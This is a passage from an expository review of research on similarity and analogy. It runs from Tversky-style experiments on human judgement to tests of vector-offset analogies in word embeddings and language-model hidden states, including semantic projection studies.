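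Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, point to a simpler explanation, a substitution effect that Medin and others had raised in 1995. Suppose some people think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country. If Sweden is the only Scandinavian option, they all choose it, but if Norway is also an option, they divide their choices between the two. Sweden is then chosen less often, even though nobody has changed their mind about how similar it is to Austria.

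Counting each choice of the third option as a choice of the country it resembles gives a rough check on Tversky's figures. With Poland present, Sweden then gets 49% and Hungary 51%. With Norway present, Sweden gets 40% and Hungary 60%, so the apparent shift of 35 points away from Sweden shrinks to 9. This correction probably goes too far, since some people may have preferred Norway for its own sake. The effect for the faces is larger even after the correction, with the share of people who chose a frowning face falling from 44% to 20%. Tversky and Gati's own ranking version of the country experiment gives another reason for caution, because replacing Poland with Norway reduced the share of people who ranked Sweden first by only 3 points.

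Evers and Lakens repeated both experiments with larger groups and registered their plans in advance. After choosing, participants also ranked all three options. Rankings remove the substitution effect because they show whether people put Sweden above Hungary, regardless of where they put the third country.

| Participants and material | Shift in choices (percentage points) | Shift in rankings (percentage points) |
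|---|---|---|
| Dutch students, faces | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| US online workers, faces | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Dutch students, countries | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| US online workers, countries | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted, and the figures for choices average the changes for the two competing options. Across the four studies, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations, smaller than Tversky's but statistically significant. The effect on rankings was 0.09 and not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25. So Evers and Lakens replicated the pattern in Tversky's data but found little evidence for his explanation, at least with countries. The results for faces are less clear, because one of the two groups showed a substantial effect that substitution can't explain. Evers and Lakens suggest that this effect may be due to chance, or that diagnosticity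 works only for features people can see directly.

Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, had already found evidence against the grouping explanation. Their participants chose which of three drawings was most similar to a standard. Sometimes one of the two stronger candidates shared a feature, such as a smile, with the weakest drawing but not with the standard. Tversky's account predicts that people will group those two drawings together, apart from the standard, and choose that candidate less often. Participants instead chose it slightly more often than its rival (50.2% against 49.0%). Goldstone and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to dimensions on which the drawings take many different values, whether or not those dimensions form neat groups. The influence on choice is weak, however, with differences of only one or two percentage points.

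### Choices that go in a circle

The same paper contains a result that is much harder to reconcile with a fixed distance. On each trial, 58 students saw a wedge-shaped standard and two other wedges, and chose the one more similar to the standard. The candidates differed from the standard in angle, size and colour by the following numbers of steps:

| Candidate | Angle | Size | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
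| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Any fixed weighting gives each candidate one distance from the standard, so it can only rank the three candidates or leave them tied. But 25 of the 58 students usually chose B over A, C over B, and A over C, and another eight showed the reverse pattern. If everyone had chosen at random, about 14 or 15 students would have shown one of these two circular patterns, but 33 did.

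Changing weights explain the common pattern. In each comparison, the students seem to have given extra weight to whichever dimension best separated the two candidates. A and B differ most in angle, and doubling the weight of angle gives distances of 9 for A and 7 for B, so B is closer. B and C differ most in colour, and doubling colour gives 9 for B and 7 for C. C and A differ most in size, and doubling size gives 9 for C and 7 for A.

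This selection rule is useful to a defender of projection because it is simple and needs no prior understanding of the point of the comparison. But it may matter only when the candidates are nearly tied. Goldstone and colleagues used the first half of each session to adjust the drawings until the three dimensions mattered about equally to that student, and they found no circular choices in pilot tests without this adjustment. The experiment is good evidence that weights can change within a task, but it gives little idea of how much they change in everyday judgements.

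### Features that come from the comparison

All the explanations so far assume that the features exist before the comparison and that context changes only their weights. Medin and colleagues tested this assumption as part of their reply to Goodman, which argued that the process of comparing two things determines the respects in which they are compared.

In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Many sets included an ambiguous drawing. One looked like a comb with either three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer took the bump at its right end to be a prong or part of the base. Some students compared it with a drawing that clearly had three prongs, and others with one that clearly had four. On average, 15.75 students described an ambiguous drawing in a way that fitted the drawing they compared it with, and 4.86 in a way that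 fitted the alternative they had not seen.

The same tendency appeared, more weakly, when students listed differences, so it did not arise only because people look harder for things in common. Someone comparing the ambiguous comb with the four-pronged one would say that its last prong was warped, which treats the bump as a prong. When the drawings were not ambiguous, students instead mostly mentioned features that set the two apart.

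This result is hard to explain with any model that fixes each object's coordinates before weighting them, because no weighting turns three prongs into four. A projection model could explain it if the representation contained both readings and context selected one, but the representation would then be richer than a single point with one value for each feature. Medin and colleagues concede that the experiment does not separate comparison from other effects of context. Perhaps seeing a three-pronged comb just beforehand would have been enough to produce the same reading, without any comparison.

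In another of their experiments, which used familiar things, the direction of a comparison affected which features people mentioned. Students were more likely to mention that both animals live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Over all 17 pairs of words, two judges agreed that 368 of the shared features suited the referent better and 312 suited the subject better. The imbalance is modest, and the instructions told students to think about the referent first, but it suggests an explanation of asymmetry that differs from Tversky's. Reversing a comparison may change which shared features come to mind, as well as how much the distinctive ones count. In the moneylender example, this would suggest that the noun after "is a" determines which features are selected.

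In another result that Medin and colleagues describe, people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. But other people, who had to place a Doberman in one of two groups, thought it more likely to belong with a boar, a lion and a shark than with a boar, a lion and a raccoon. The boar, lion and shark are all ferocious, and this shared feature becomes important when people see them together. Adding up the Doberman's separate similarities to the members of each group would wrongly predict that people choose the group with the raccoon.

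Goodman could still reply that an explanation in terms of ferocity no longer needs similarity. Medin and colleagues answer that people usually combine many respects at once, and that how they combine them also needs explaining. They suggest, as an intuition rather than a finding, that someone told that an unfamiliar animal is similar to a zebra will probably expect it to have hooves, even if nobody mentioned hooves. This is a reasonable defence of similarity as a topic for psychology, but it is less helpful to the projection model, because features that emerge only from a comparison cannot guide that comparison.

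### Attributes and relations

The contrast model, like any fixed weighting of features, adds up separate contributions. In a 1991 study that Medin and colleagues summarise, Goldstone, Medin and Gentner tested whether matching attributes and matching relations really add up in this way. Participants saw a standard made of several shapes and chose which of two alternatives was more similar to it. Apart from what all four alternatives had in common, they matched the standard as follows:

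| Alternative | Matching attributes | Matching relations |
|---|---|---|
| A | a triangle, the shading | none |
| B | a triangle | all shapes have the same shading as one another |
| C | the shading | two shapes are the same as each other |
| D | none | both of the relations above |

B has the relation "same shading as one another" where A has a match in shading, and D differs from C in the same way. If each match added a fixed amount to similarity, this difference would have the same effect in both pairs. But people tended to favour A over B and D over C. An extra attribute or relation counted for more when the alternatives' existing matches were mostly of the same kind.

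So a single set of weights for all these alternatives cannot explain the results. A model that first selects either attributes or relations, depending on which match better, would produce the pattern, and a process of alignment might too. The effect also appeared with large letters made out of small ones, so it is not specific to relations. People preferred two matches at the same level, large or small, to one at each. Some participants may simply have found the question ambiguous and guessed which kind of similarity the experimenters meant.

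An experiment by Arthur Markman and Gentner provides better evidence for alignment. People saw one picture of a woman receiving something and another of a similar-looking woman giving something to a squirrel, and had to say which thing in the second picture went with the woman in the first. They chose the squirrel, which also receives something, far more often if they had first judged how similar the two pictures were. Control groups showed that the extra time looking at the pictures did not explain this difference. Judging similarity apparently led people to match the roles in the two scenes, as structure-mapping theory predicts, even though nobody had asked them for an analogy.

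### From a rating to a process

Markman and Gentner needed a second question because a similarity rating doesn't show how a person compared the pictures. Two people may both rate a pair 12 out of 20, one because the women look alike and the other because the roles correspond.

Similarity ratings also depend on how people use the scale. In an earlier study, people rated string instruments as more similar to one another when the set also included a clarinet. The clarinet may have made "string instrument" a more salient feature, but people may also have raised these ratings to offset the low ones for the clarinet and keep their average steady. Tversky and Gati avoided this problem by asking only about pairs of neighbouring countries on the same continent. Some lists mixed European and American pairs, and others kept them apart. Ratings averaged 0.57 points higher on the 20-point scale in the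 mixed lists. This difference is harder to attribute to how people used the scale, but it was again small, and 5 of the 16 pairs were rated lower in the mixed lists.

Other measures of similarity only partly agree with ratings. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which ratings correlated −.59 with how quickly people decided whether two things were the same or different. They note that a single difference can settle that decision, whereas a rating may draw on many features. In another study, the correlation between people's decision times under different deadlines grew weaker as the deadlines moved further apart. There is also evidence that shared attributes become available earlier than shared relations. Someone who starts with a crude distance and then aligns the relations could therefore give the same final rating as someone who aligned them from the start, and only measurements taken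 before the final rating could distinguish the two.

Ratings are also an indirect guide to analogy because interpreting a metaphor reverses the task of judging similarity. Tversky pointed out that people judging similarity take a set of features for granted and assess how well two things match, whereas people interpreting a simile take the match for granted and search for features that justify it. His example was "An essay is like a fish", which is puzzling until one thinks of a head, a body and perhaps a flip of the tail at the end. Few people would rate essays and fish as similar, and a low rating would not show how readers find the shared features. Tversky described this search as scanning the features of the referent (the fish) for ones that apply to the subject (the essay), but left open how people do it.

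## Tests of vector arithmetic on word analogies

Someone who reads "an essay is like a fish" has to find the shared features unaided, whereas the first pair in a four-term analogy shows which difference matters. In "man is to woman as king is to what?", *man* and *woman* differ mainly in sex, and the answer should differ from *king* in the same way. The parallelogram rule estimates the answer's vector by subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *woman* and adding the result to the vector for *king*.

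### From animal names to word2vec

The rule comes from Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*. They used a map of 30 mammals that Nancy Henley had made from people's ratings of how dissimilar the animals were. Its three dimensions were roughly size, ferocity and humanness. They reasoned that if distance on the map measures similarity, then an analogy is a similarity judgement that takes account of direction as well as distance. In the analogy "A is to B as C is to what?", the ideal answer lies at the same distance and in the same direction from C as B does from A, at the point B − A + C. The closer an available answer is to that point, the more likely people should be to choose it.

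They illustrated this by placing family terms at the corners of a cube. Each term has three coordinates of 0 or 1, which amount to generation, whether the relative is on a side branch of the family, and sex. *Son* is (0, 0, 0), *daughter* is (0, 0, 1) and *uncle* is (1, 1, 0). For "son is to daughter as uncle is to what?", the rule gives (0, 0, 1) − (0, 0, 0) + (1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1), which is *aunt*.

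In the first experiment, 35 students ranked four possible answers to each of 30 problems made from randomly chosen animals. One problem was "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", and the students' favourite answer was *cow*. Across all the problems, students' first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The second experiment was a stricter test, using 12 pairs of problems with almost the same ideal point on Henley's map, such as "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "Beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" People given the same four options should therefore answer both problems in a pair alike. Their answers were broadly similar, which also counts against the idea that people just pick the animal closest to C. But the differences were larger than chance would produce. Rumelhart and Abrahamson attributed this to a few odd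 comparisons, though even without the two worst, differences as large as those that remained would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

They then used analogies to teach 25 people about three imaginary animals. One, the "bof", belonged between the elephant and the camel. People's later ratings of how much the bof differed from each real animal correlated .95 with the distances on the map, and several people said it was like a camel or a giraffe. This is good evidence that people can use an analogy to locate a new concept, at least among mammals, where a few dimensions capture most of what people know about them.

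The rule attracted little further work until 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which learns word vectors from text by training a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word. GloVe, released in 2014, counts how often words appear near each other and fits vectors whose inner products match the logarithms of those counts. Neither method trains on analogies, yet in both the vector for *woman* − *man* + *king* is close to the vector for *queen*.

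Mikolov's group also published a test of 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Nine categories were grammatical, such as plurals, and the other five included capitals and currencies. By 2017, when Rogers, Drozd and Li published *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, word vectors were scoring roughly 40% to 75% on the test. Random guesses would almost never be right because the vocabulary is so large.

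### What the subtraction cancels

The following scores are invented, and the last column stands for the band Queen.

| Word | Person | Royal | Female | Rock music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| king | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 9 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Subtracting *man* from *woman* gives (0, 0, 8, 0). Both words have a 9 for being a person, so the subtraction cancels it. Adding the difference to *king* gives (9, 9, 8, 0), which is 3 away from *queen*, 8 from *king* and 9 from *woman*.

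In general, the distance from a candidate D to the ideal point is

$$|D-(B-A+C)|=|(D-C)-(B-A)|$$

The right-hand side compares two differences, or offsets. Subtraction removes whatever A and B have in common, and whatever C and D have in common. If we added the same vector, however large, to both *king* and *queen*, the analogy would fit equally well, although both words would be far from *man* and *woman*. The parallelogram rule therefore discards information that a raw distance between words would keep, and evidence for the rule does not support the view that analogous things lie close together.

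Subtraction removes what the two words of a pair share and keeps every respect in which they differ, relevant or not, so it is not a projection onto relevant features either. The 3 for rock music stays in the difference between *king* and *queen* and makes the match inexact, whereas a projection onto the royal and female columns would have removed it. If the 3 were a 9, *queen* would be 9 away from the ideal point and *king* would be nearest at 8, so the rule would complete the analogy as "man is to woman as king is to king".

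### Excluded words and close neighbours

With real word vectors, the word nearest to B − A + C is nearly always C or B. Programs that apply the rule normally exclude A, B and C as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that in word2vec vectors the nearest word was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%.

People doing the task would also rule out the given words, as Linzen acknowledged. The trouble is what the restriction hides. For vectors of equal length, ranking words w by their cosine with the ideal point is the same as ranking them by

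$$\cos(w,B)-\cos(w,A)+\cos(w,C)$$

The last term is the similarity of the answer to C. If A and B are very similar, the first two terms nearly cancel and the rule returns a close neighbour of C, whatever the relation. To measure this effect, Linzen compared the rule with two baselines. The rule averaged 60% over the 14 categories. Ignoring A and B and choosing the nearest neighbour of C averaged 24%, but reached 70% for plurals. Subtracting the offset from C instead of adding it still gave 45% on plurals, because *bananas* is already close to *banana*.

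Linzen found the same problem by reversing the questions. If the offset from city to state is consistent, so is the offset from state to city, but accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on US cities and from 90% to 53% on common capitals. Success on the test therefore depends partly on which words happen to be neighbours. The rule still beat the simpler methods in every category, so the offset also contributes to accuracy.

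Rogers and colleagues used a harder test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. Vector arithmetic became less accurate as the three given words and the answer got farther apart. With GloVe vectors, its accuracy was 59% on inflections such as *strong* and *stronger*, 26% on general knowledge, and 8% on derived words such as *home* and *homeless*.

Closeness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rogers and colleagues also show that the rule can fail while the distance to the answer stays fixed. They asked for the word that stands to *marry* as *reacquire* stands to *acquire*, then repeated the question with nine other verb pairs. The correct answer is always *remarry*, so its distance from *marry* never changes. Only *apply* and *reapply* produced it. *Acquire* and *reacquire* gave *fiancée*, and *engage* and *reengage* gave *eloped*. The offsets for "do again" evidently differ from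 verb to verb.

How much they differ matters, because the test is less forgiving than it looks. The ideal point is one offset away from C. Its distance from the right answer is the mismatch between the two offsets. If the offsets are equally long and at an angle θ to each other, the right answer is nearer than C only when

$$2\sin(\theta/2)<1$$

that is, when θ is under 60° and the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. Offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would be far more alike than random directions in a space of 300 dimensions, and the rule would still answer C. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) makes much the same diagnosis, that the offsets are too dissimilar to support this particular arithmetic, and finds with more direct measures that several sets of word vectors do have consistent offsets for many relations. Linzen's 93% is a strong objection to the test as a measure and a much weaker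 one to the idea of shared directions.

Rogers and colleagues also tried another method, and its results support this reading. It learns from many pairs what the right-hand words have in common (*sister*, *wife* and *woman*, say), then finds the word closest to *king* that belongs to that class. It was considerably more accurate than the parallelogram rule, and it did just as well without excluding the given words. It too did better when the answer was nearby. The vectors therefore contained information that a single subtraction did not capture. The method is also close to comparison by features, since it first establishes the property the answer must have and then measures distance. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, still lists the exclusion of the given words and the dependence on closeness among the known problems with vector offsets.

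### The answers people give

The designers of these tests decided beforehand which answers counted as correct. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) instead asked 486 people to complete analogies in their own words, and collected about 30 answers to each question. On average, only about half of the people who answered a question gave the most common answer.

Peterson and colleagues then ranked the whole vocabulary by three rules and checked how high people's answers ranked. The first was the parallelogram rule, and the second was local similarity, which ranks words by closeness to C and ignores A and B. The third, a heuristic from the 1990s, ranks words by closeness to C if A is closer to B than to C, and by closeness to B otherwise. Local similarity did slightly better than the parallelogram rule. When the two ranked an answer differently, local similarity ranked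 it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. For the most common answer to each question, the parallelogram rule had a small advantage that was not statistically significant.

This result is a problem for the rule, because a method that never uses the first pair cannot be solving an analogy. Peterson and colleagues recognized that people who felt rushed or confused might have just written down something related to C, so they ran a second experiment to separate the quality of an analogy from the difficulty of thinking of one. In 6,200 comparisons, people were given two pairs of words and rated how similar the relations in them were. The parallelogram rule predicts high ratings when the offsets of the two pairs point the same way. It predicted ratings well for relations between a user and a tool, such as *farmer* and *tractor*, but failed completely for synonyms and opposites.

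Both failures make sense geometrically. The vectors for synonyms such as *car* and *auto* are almost the same, so the direction of the offset between them is mostly noise. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a short offset is what marks such a pair. *Old* and *young* differ in age, while *smooth* and *rough* differ in texture, so there is no reason for the offsets of these opposites to be parallel. Measuring the distance between offsets instead of the angle between them helped with opposites, but no single measure worked for every relation.

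Two further experiments applied Tversky's tests to relations. The order in which people saw two word pairs made a statistically significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, where chance would give about 25. When *angry* and *smile* came before *exhausted* and *run*, people rated the similarity of the two relations at 4.76 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.36 in the other order. People who see *angry* and *smile* first may notice that anger makes people reluctant to smile, much as exhaustion makes them reluctant to run. If they see *exhausted* and *run* first, they may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't make people angry.

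The other experiment used sets of three word pairs, such as *nurse* and *patient*, *mother* and *baby*, and *frog* and *tadpole*. The first two pairs make a good analogy because one person cares for the other, and the last two do because one is the adult form of the other. But the first and last pairs make a poor analogy. In 9 of the 12 sets, the ratings violated the triangle inequality by a statistically reliable margin. The test relies on a formula for turning ratings into distances, which treats the top of the scale as a distance of zero. Peterson and colleagues had also chosen the sets to produce violations.

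Even so, the example shows a gap in the rule. The offset from *mother* to *baby* is one fixed vector that contains both the caring and the difference in age, but the comparison with *nurse* and *patient* needs only the caring. Peterson and colleagues conclude that a model with a fixed point for each word and a fixed offset for each pair cannot account for this, though they do not rule out a version in which context changes the vectors. That version would select features of an offset, much as the projection model selects features of a thing.

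### Better answers from language models

If people often fail to think of the best answer, their answers are poor evidence about what makes an analogy good. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, a revision of *Parallelograms Strike Back*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) looked for better answers from language models. They gave 846 of Peterson's problems to six models (GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma-3-27B), and each model answered each problem 40 times. They then recruited 390 people, excluding 13% for inattention, to rate from 1 to 7 how well the relation between C and D matched the relation between A and B. The raters judged 4,048 analogies drawn from both human and model answers.

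Five of the six models received slightly higher average ratings than people did, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The smaller Qwen3 model showed no difference. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models had given, 217 were rated higher than the best human answer to the same problem. For example, for "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", the model answer *shock* averaged 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, averaged 5.62.

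Liu and colleagues next tested why the models' advantage over people varied between problems. They measured parallelogram alignment, the cosine between B − A and D − C, in GloVe vectors. The models' advantage in ratings was larger on problems where their answers had a larger advantage in alignment, with a standardised coefficient β of about .2. (A β of 1 would mean that ratings rose by one standard deviation for every standard deviation of alignment.) Local similarity did not predict a larger advantage. Closeness to C predicted a slightly smaller one, with a β of −.10, and the heuristic from the 1990s predicted no difference. The advantage was also larger for rarer words, but alignment still predicted it after Liu and colleagues controlled for rarity.

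The models' advantage came from people's weaker answers. The most common answer to a problem made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models' responses, and the remaining human answers included many poor ones. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and Gemma and the smaller Qwen3 did slightly worse. Alignment still predicted which of the two answers raters preferred (β between .19 and .23). This makes the finding more convincing because it doesn't depend on one group having given more bad answers.

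Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do well because their own vectors form better parallelograms. They measured alignment in hidden states from every fourth layer of the four models whose internals are public.

| Vectors used to measure alignment | β for predicting ratings |
|---|---|
| GloVe | .19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | .09 |
| Qwen3-32B | .04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | .04 |
| Qwen3-235B | .03 |

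The figures for the language models come from words presented alone. Hidden states for the same words inside the full analogy did even worse. A 2014 method that gives each word a single vector therefore predicts people's judgements better than the hidden states of models that write better analogies than most people do. However, the test compares whole hidden states, so it could miss parallelograms that exist only in a selected subspace. It also measures what the states predict, not how the models reach their answers. Function vectors (directions that carry a task inside a model) offer another explanation of how they do so.

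Liu and colleagues trained a single transformation of all the GloVe vectors to make them form better parallelograms. They trained it on 123,454 analogies built from 4,422 word pairs. To keep the test fair, they removed any pair that had occurred in the human or model answers.

| Answers that the parallelogram rule recovers | Original GloVe | Transformed GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers, first guess | 4.8% | 9.8% |
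| Human answers, first ten guesses | 22.4% | 29.9% |
| Model answers, first guess | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Model answers, first ten guesses | 27.3% | 38.0% |

The correlation between people's ratings and the cosine of each answer with the ideal point also rose, from .16 to .24. Doubling the rate of correct first guesses is a substantial gain from a single transformation applied to every word and relation. The original vectors therefore contained more relational information than could be recovered from their untransformed geometry. Because the transformation is the same for all problems, it corresponds to a fixed W in the weighted distance formula. The gain shows that better weights exist, but it is not evidence that people change the weights from one analogy to the next.

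### Judging an analogy and producing one

Liu and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that the parallelogram rule accounts for which analogies people find good. They do not claim that people or models produce answers by vector arithmetic. Earlier experiments fit this distinction. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's students only chose among given answers, and the rule did less well when Peterson and colleagues asked people to supply their own.

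For production, local similarity is still the better predictor when measured by the average rank of the answers people gave. The same is true for the language models' answers, and even with the transformed vectors. Time pressure can't explain the result for the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that most good answers are close to C, as *queen* is to *king*, and that a word near C is a safe guess when the relation between A and B is unclear.

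The average rank is also a misleading measure. Half of the parallelogram rule's average rank on human responses comes from 1% of the answers, because the rule sometimes places an answer hundreds of thousands of words down the list. Among the top 33 candidates, the rule recovers more human answers than local similarity does, and with the transformed vectors it keeps this lead to rank 93. Local similarity misses by less, but this matters little for predicting what a person will say.

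The evidence on judgement favours the rule but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Across all the rated analogies, alignment in GloVe correlated with the ratings at .19, which corresponds to under 4% of the variance. The ratings are also imperfect. For "diary is to person as biography is to what?", raters preferred *author* to *subject*, though a diary is as much about a person as written by one. The new results don't overturn Peterson's experiment on ratings, which had already tested judgement directly and found relations for which the rule fails. Contraries such as *happy* and *sad* provide little evidence in Liu's comparison, because people and models gave nearly the same answers to them.

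The rule failed earlier partly because people did not think of good answers, as Liu and colleagues argue, and partly because the rule itself is limited. It would have trouble with a pair that has two relations, like *mother* and *baby*, even if everyone always found the best word.

### Where the parallelograms come from

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words occur near each other, and it is not obvious why this should produce parallelograms. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the parallelograms by assuming that each word has a set of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and that each attribute independently affects which other words occur nearby.

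In the simplest version, each attribute k has a strength sₖ between 0 and 1. Two words that agree on the attribute occur together 1 + sₖ times as often as chance would predict, and two words that disagree on it occur together 1 − sₖ times as often. With several attributes, the factors multiply. Suppose *royal* and *female* both have a strength of 0.6. *King* and *queen* agree on the first and disagree on the second, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 times as often as chance would predict. *Man* and *queen* disagree on both, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

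Word2vec and GloVe work, in effect, with the logarithms of such ratios, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. If αₖ is +1 for a word that has the attribute and −1 for one that lacks it, then for words i and j

$$\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)}=\text{constant}+\sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_k(i)\,\alpha_k(j),\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

The sum is an inner product. The learning method looks for vectors with these inner products, and it can get them by giving each word the coordinates √γₖ · αₖ, apart from a constant part that all words share and a possible rotation of the whole space. With a strength of 0.6, √γ is about 0.83:

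| Word | Royal | Female |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| king | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.83 |

*Woman* − *man* + *king* is then exactly *queen*. The words sit at the corners of a rectangle, or of a box if there are three attributes, like Rumelhart and Abrahamson's family terms. The positions here follow from the statistics of text, whereas in 1973 they were assigned by hand. The numbers √γₖ work as salience weights, because an attribute that has more influence on which words appear near a given word gets a longer side of the box.

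In real vocabularies, most combinations of attributes have no word. In one simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the possible words and added noise to the rest, and the rule still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. In their tests on Wikipedia, vectors made from the logarithms of the ratios solved more analogies than vectors made from the ratios themselves. The theory predicts this, because without the logarithm extra dimensions start to encode products of attributes. When they erased all direct co-occurrences of pairs such as *king* and *queen*, accuracy barely fell. According to the theory, the direction for *female* comes from how each word combines with the whole vocabulary, so a few missing pairs make little difference. The result counts against the simpler idea that the rule succeeds because writers often mention the two words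 together.

Some independent evidence supports the link with attributes. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) describes each word by a list of the roots and suffixes it contains, and finds that word2vec vectors correlate far better with these lists than with the same lists shuffled among the words.

If the theory is right, the geometry of *king* − *man* + *woman* works because the axes of the space correspond to attributes and the subtraction cancels the ones that don't change, so a successful parallelogram is a sign of features. This inference could be wrong, because the theory proves only that independent attributes are enough to produce parallelograms, and some other regularity in text might produce them too. Rogers and colleagues warned against reading offsets as semantic features, partly because features are hard to define and apply to only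 some words. Korchinski and colleagues mention a related limitation of their model, which gives a word like *bank* one list of attributes for all its meanings.

The theory also suggests why the rule can solve some relational problems without representing a relation. If each word in "farmer is to tractor as conductor is to what?" combines a field of work with a kind of thing, subtracting *farmer* from *tractor* cancels farming and leaves the change from person to tool. Adding this change to *conductor* gives a tool in the field of music, and *baton* is the natural answer. The calculation does not represent the fact that a conductor uses a baton. An advocate of aligned relations could fairly object that the problem never required the relation, and that the rule would fail where only the relation distinguishes the right answer from a wrong one.

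Some attributes have more than two values. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) combines binary attributes with a continuous one, the time of year, and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to categories and their members. With a continuous attribute, the words lie along a smooth curve, and the months form a circle. On a perfect circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. The parallelogram rule would therefore land nearest to June when completing "January is to February as July is to what?" A method that first found each month's position around the circle and then moved forward by one month would answer August.

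## Measurements of vectors before and after projection

Finding a month's position around the circle is a projection, because it ignores everything else in the month's vector. Several studies have measured how much projection helps by comparing one set of vectors, before and after projection, with human judgements or with the right answers to analogies.

### From *small* to *large*

The fullest test of semantic projection, the method that places animals on a line from *small* to *large*, is the journal version by Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. It uses GloVe vectors of 300 numbers. If the l's are the vectors for the three words meaning large, and the s's those for the three meaning small, then the line d and the score of a word w are

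$$d=\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}(l_i-s_j)=\bar l-\bar s,\qquad \text{score}(w)=\frac{w\cdot d}{|d|}$$

where the bars stand for averages. Apart from the constant |d|, the score is w · l̄ − w · s̄, or how much better the word matches the large words than the small ones.

Both ends of the line were necessary. When Grand and colleagues scored words against only one end, the median correlation with human ratings was .06, and raw distance from one end did even worse. This can happen if, for example, *mouse* has an inner product of 6 with the large words and 8 with the small ones, while *elephant* has 5 and 4. *Mouse* then scores higher than *elephant* on the large words alone, perhaps because writers mention the size of mice more often. Subtracting the small-word score from the large-word score gives −2 for *mouse* and 1 for *elephant*, which puts the two in the right order.

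The study covered nine categories (animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, US states and first names) and 17 features, such as size, danger, cost and wetness. Not every feature suits every category, so the study used 52 combinations. For each combination, 25 people rated the items on a slider from 0 to 100, whose ends were labeled with the same words that defined the line.

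The median correlation between scores and ratings was .47. Projection put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, where guessing would give 50%. The results varied widely:

| Feature | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | .94 for first names, .92 for professions, .70 for animals |
| Danger | .79 for weather, .60 for animals, .38 for sports |
| Size | .70 for mythological creatures, .67 for animals, .14 for cities |
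| Intelligence | .65 for first names, .61 for sports, .08 for animals |
| Cost | .02 for states, −.09 for clothing, −.16 for cities |

The raters agreed closely on almost every combination, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the failures. The most revealing failure is animals by weight, with a correlation of .07. Heavy animals are mostly large, and projection ordered the same animals fairly well by size, so the vectors must contain much of the information needed to order them by weight. The problem is probably the line used for weight, because words with other common meanings, such as *light*, may define a direction poorly.

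These results show that one set of vectors can produce many different orderings of the same things, which a single distance per pair cannot do. They are less informative about how people compare things, because the raters judged one item at a time and knew which feature to judge, so they never had to work out which feature mattered.

### The same test inside language models

Grand and colleagues also tried vectors from BERT, an early language model, and got a median correlation of .42, slightly below GloVe's. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) repeated the test on the hidden states of two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each of 360 words, they gave each model four prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the hidden states from one layer near the middle of the network. Ten pairs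 of antonyms defined each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

The correlations ranged from just over .3 on the weakest scale to over .8 on the strongest, and they were slightly higher in the smaller model. But the scales were far from independent. If all 32 directions were perpendicular and equally long, any three would account for 9% of their total variance. The three most important components accounted for more than 45% in the small model and 33% in the large one, and together they resembled the three dimensions that Osgood found in the 1950s. Projecting a word onto beautiful–ugly therefore keeps some of its general pleasantness too, so a high correlation with ratings of beauty doesn't mean that the line isolates beauty.

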